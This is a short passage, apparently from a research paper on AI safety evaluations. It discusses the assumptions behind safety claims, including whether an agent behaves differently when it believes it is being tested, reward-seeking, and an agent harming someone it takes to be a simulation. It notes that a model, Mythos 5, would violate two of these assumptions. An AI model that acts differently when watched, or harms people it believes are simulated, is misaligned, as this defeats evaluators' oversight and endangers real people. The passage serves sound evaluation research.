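Researchers could check the second assumption by giving two copies of the agent opposite beliefs about whether anyone is testing them, much as Højmark and colleagues did in their study of reward-seeking. The third assumption is about the agent's beliefs, which its preferences do not determine, as the causal bounds for the medical system showed. An agent that strongly prefers not to harm people may still harm someone it believes is a simulation.

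Mythos 5's behaviour would violate the last two assumptions. The developers would then have to limit the claim to conditions in which the assumptions hold, or base it on something other than the agent's preferences. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend the second option for the tests themselves, using environments where a model could not harm an outsider even if it tried.
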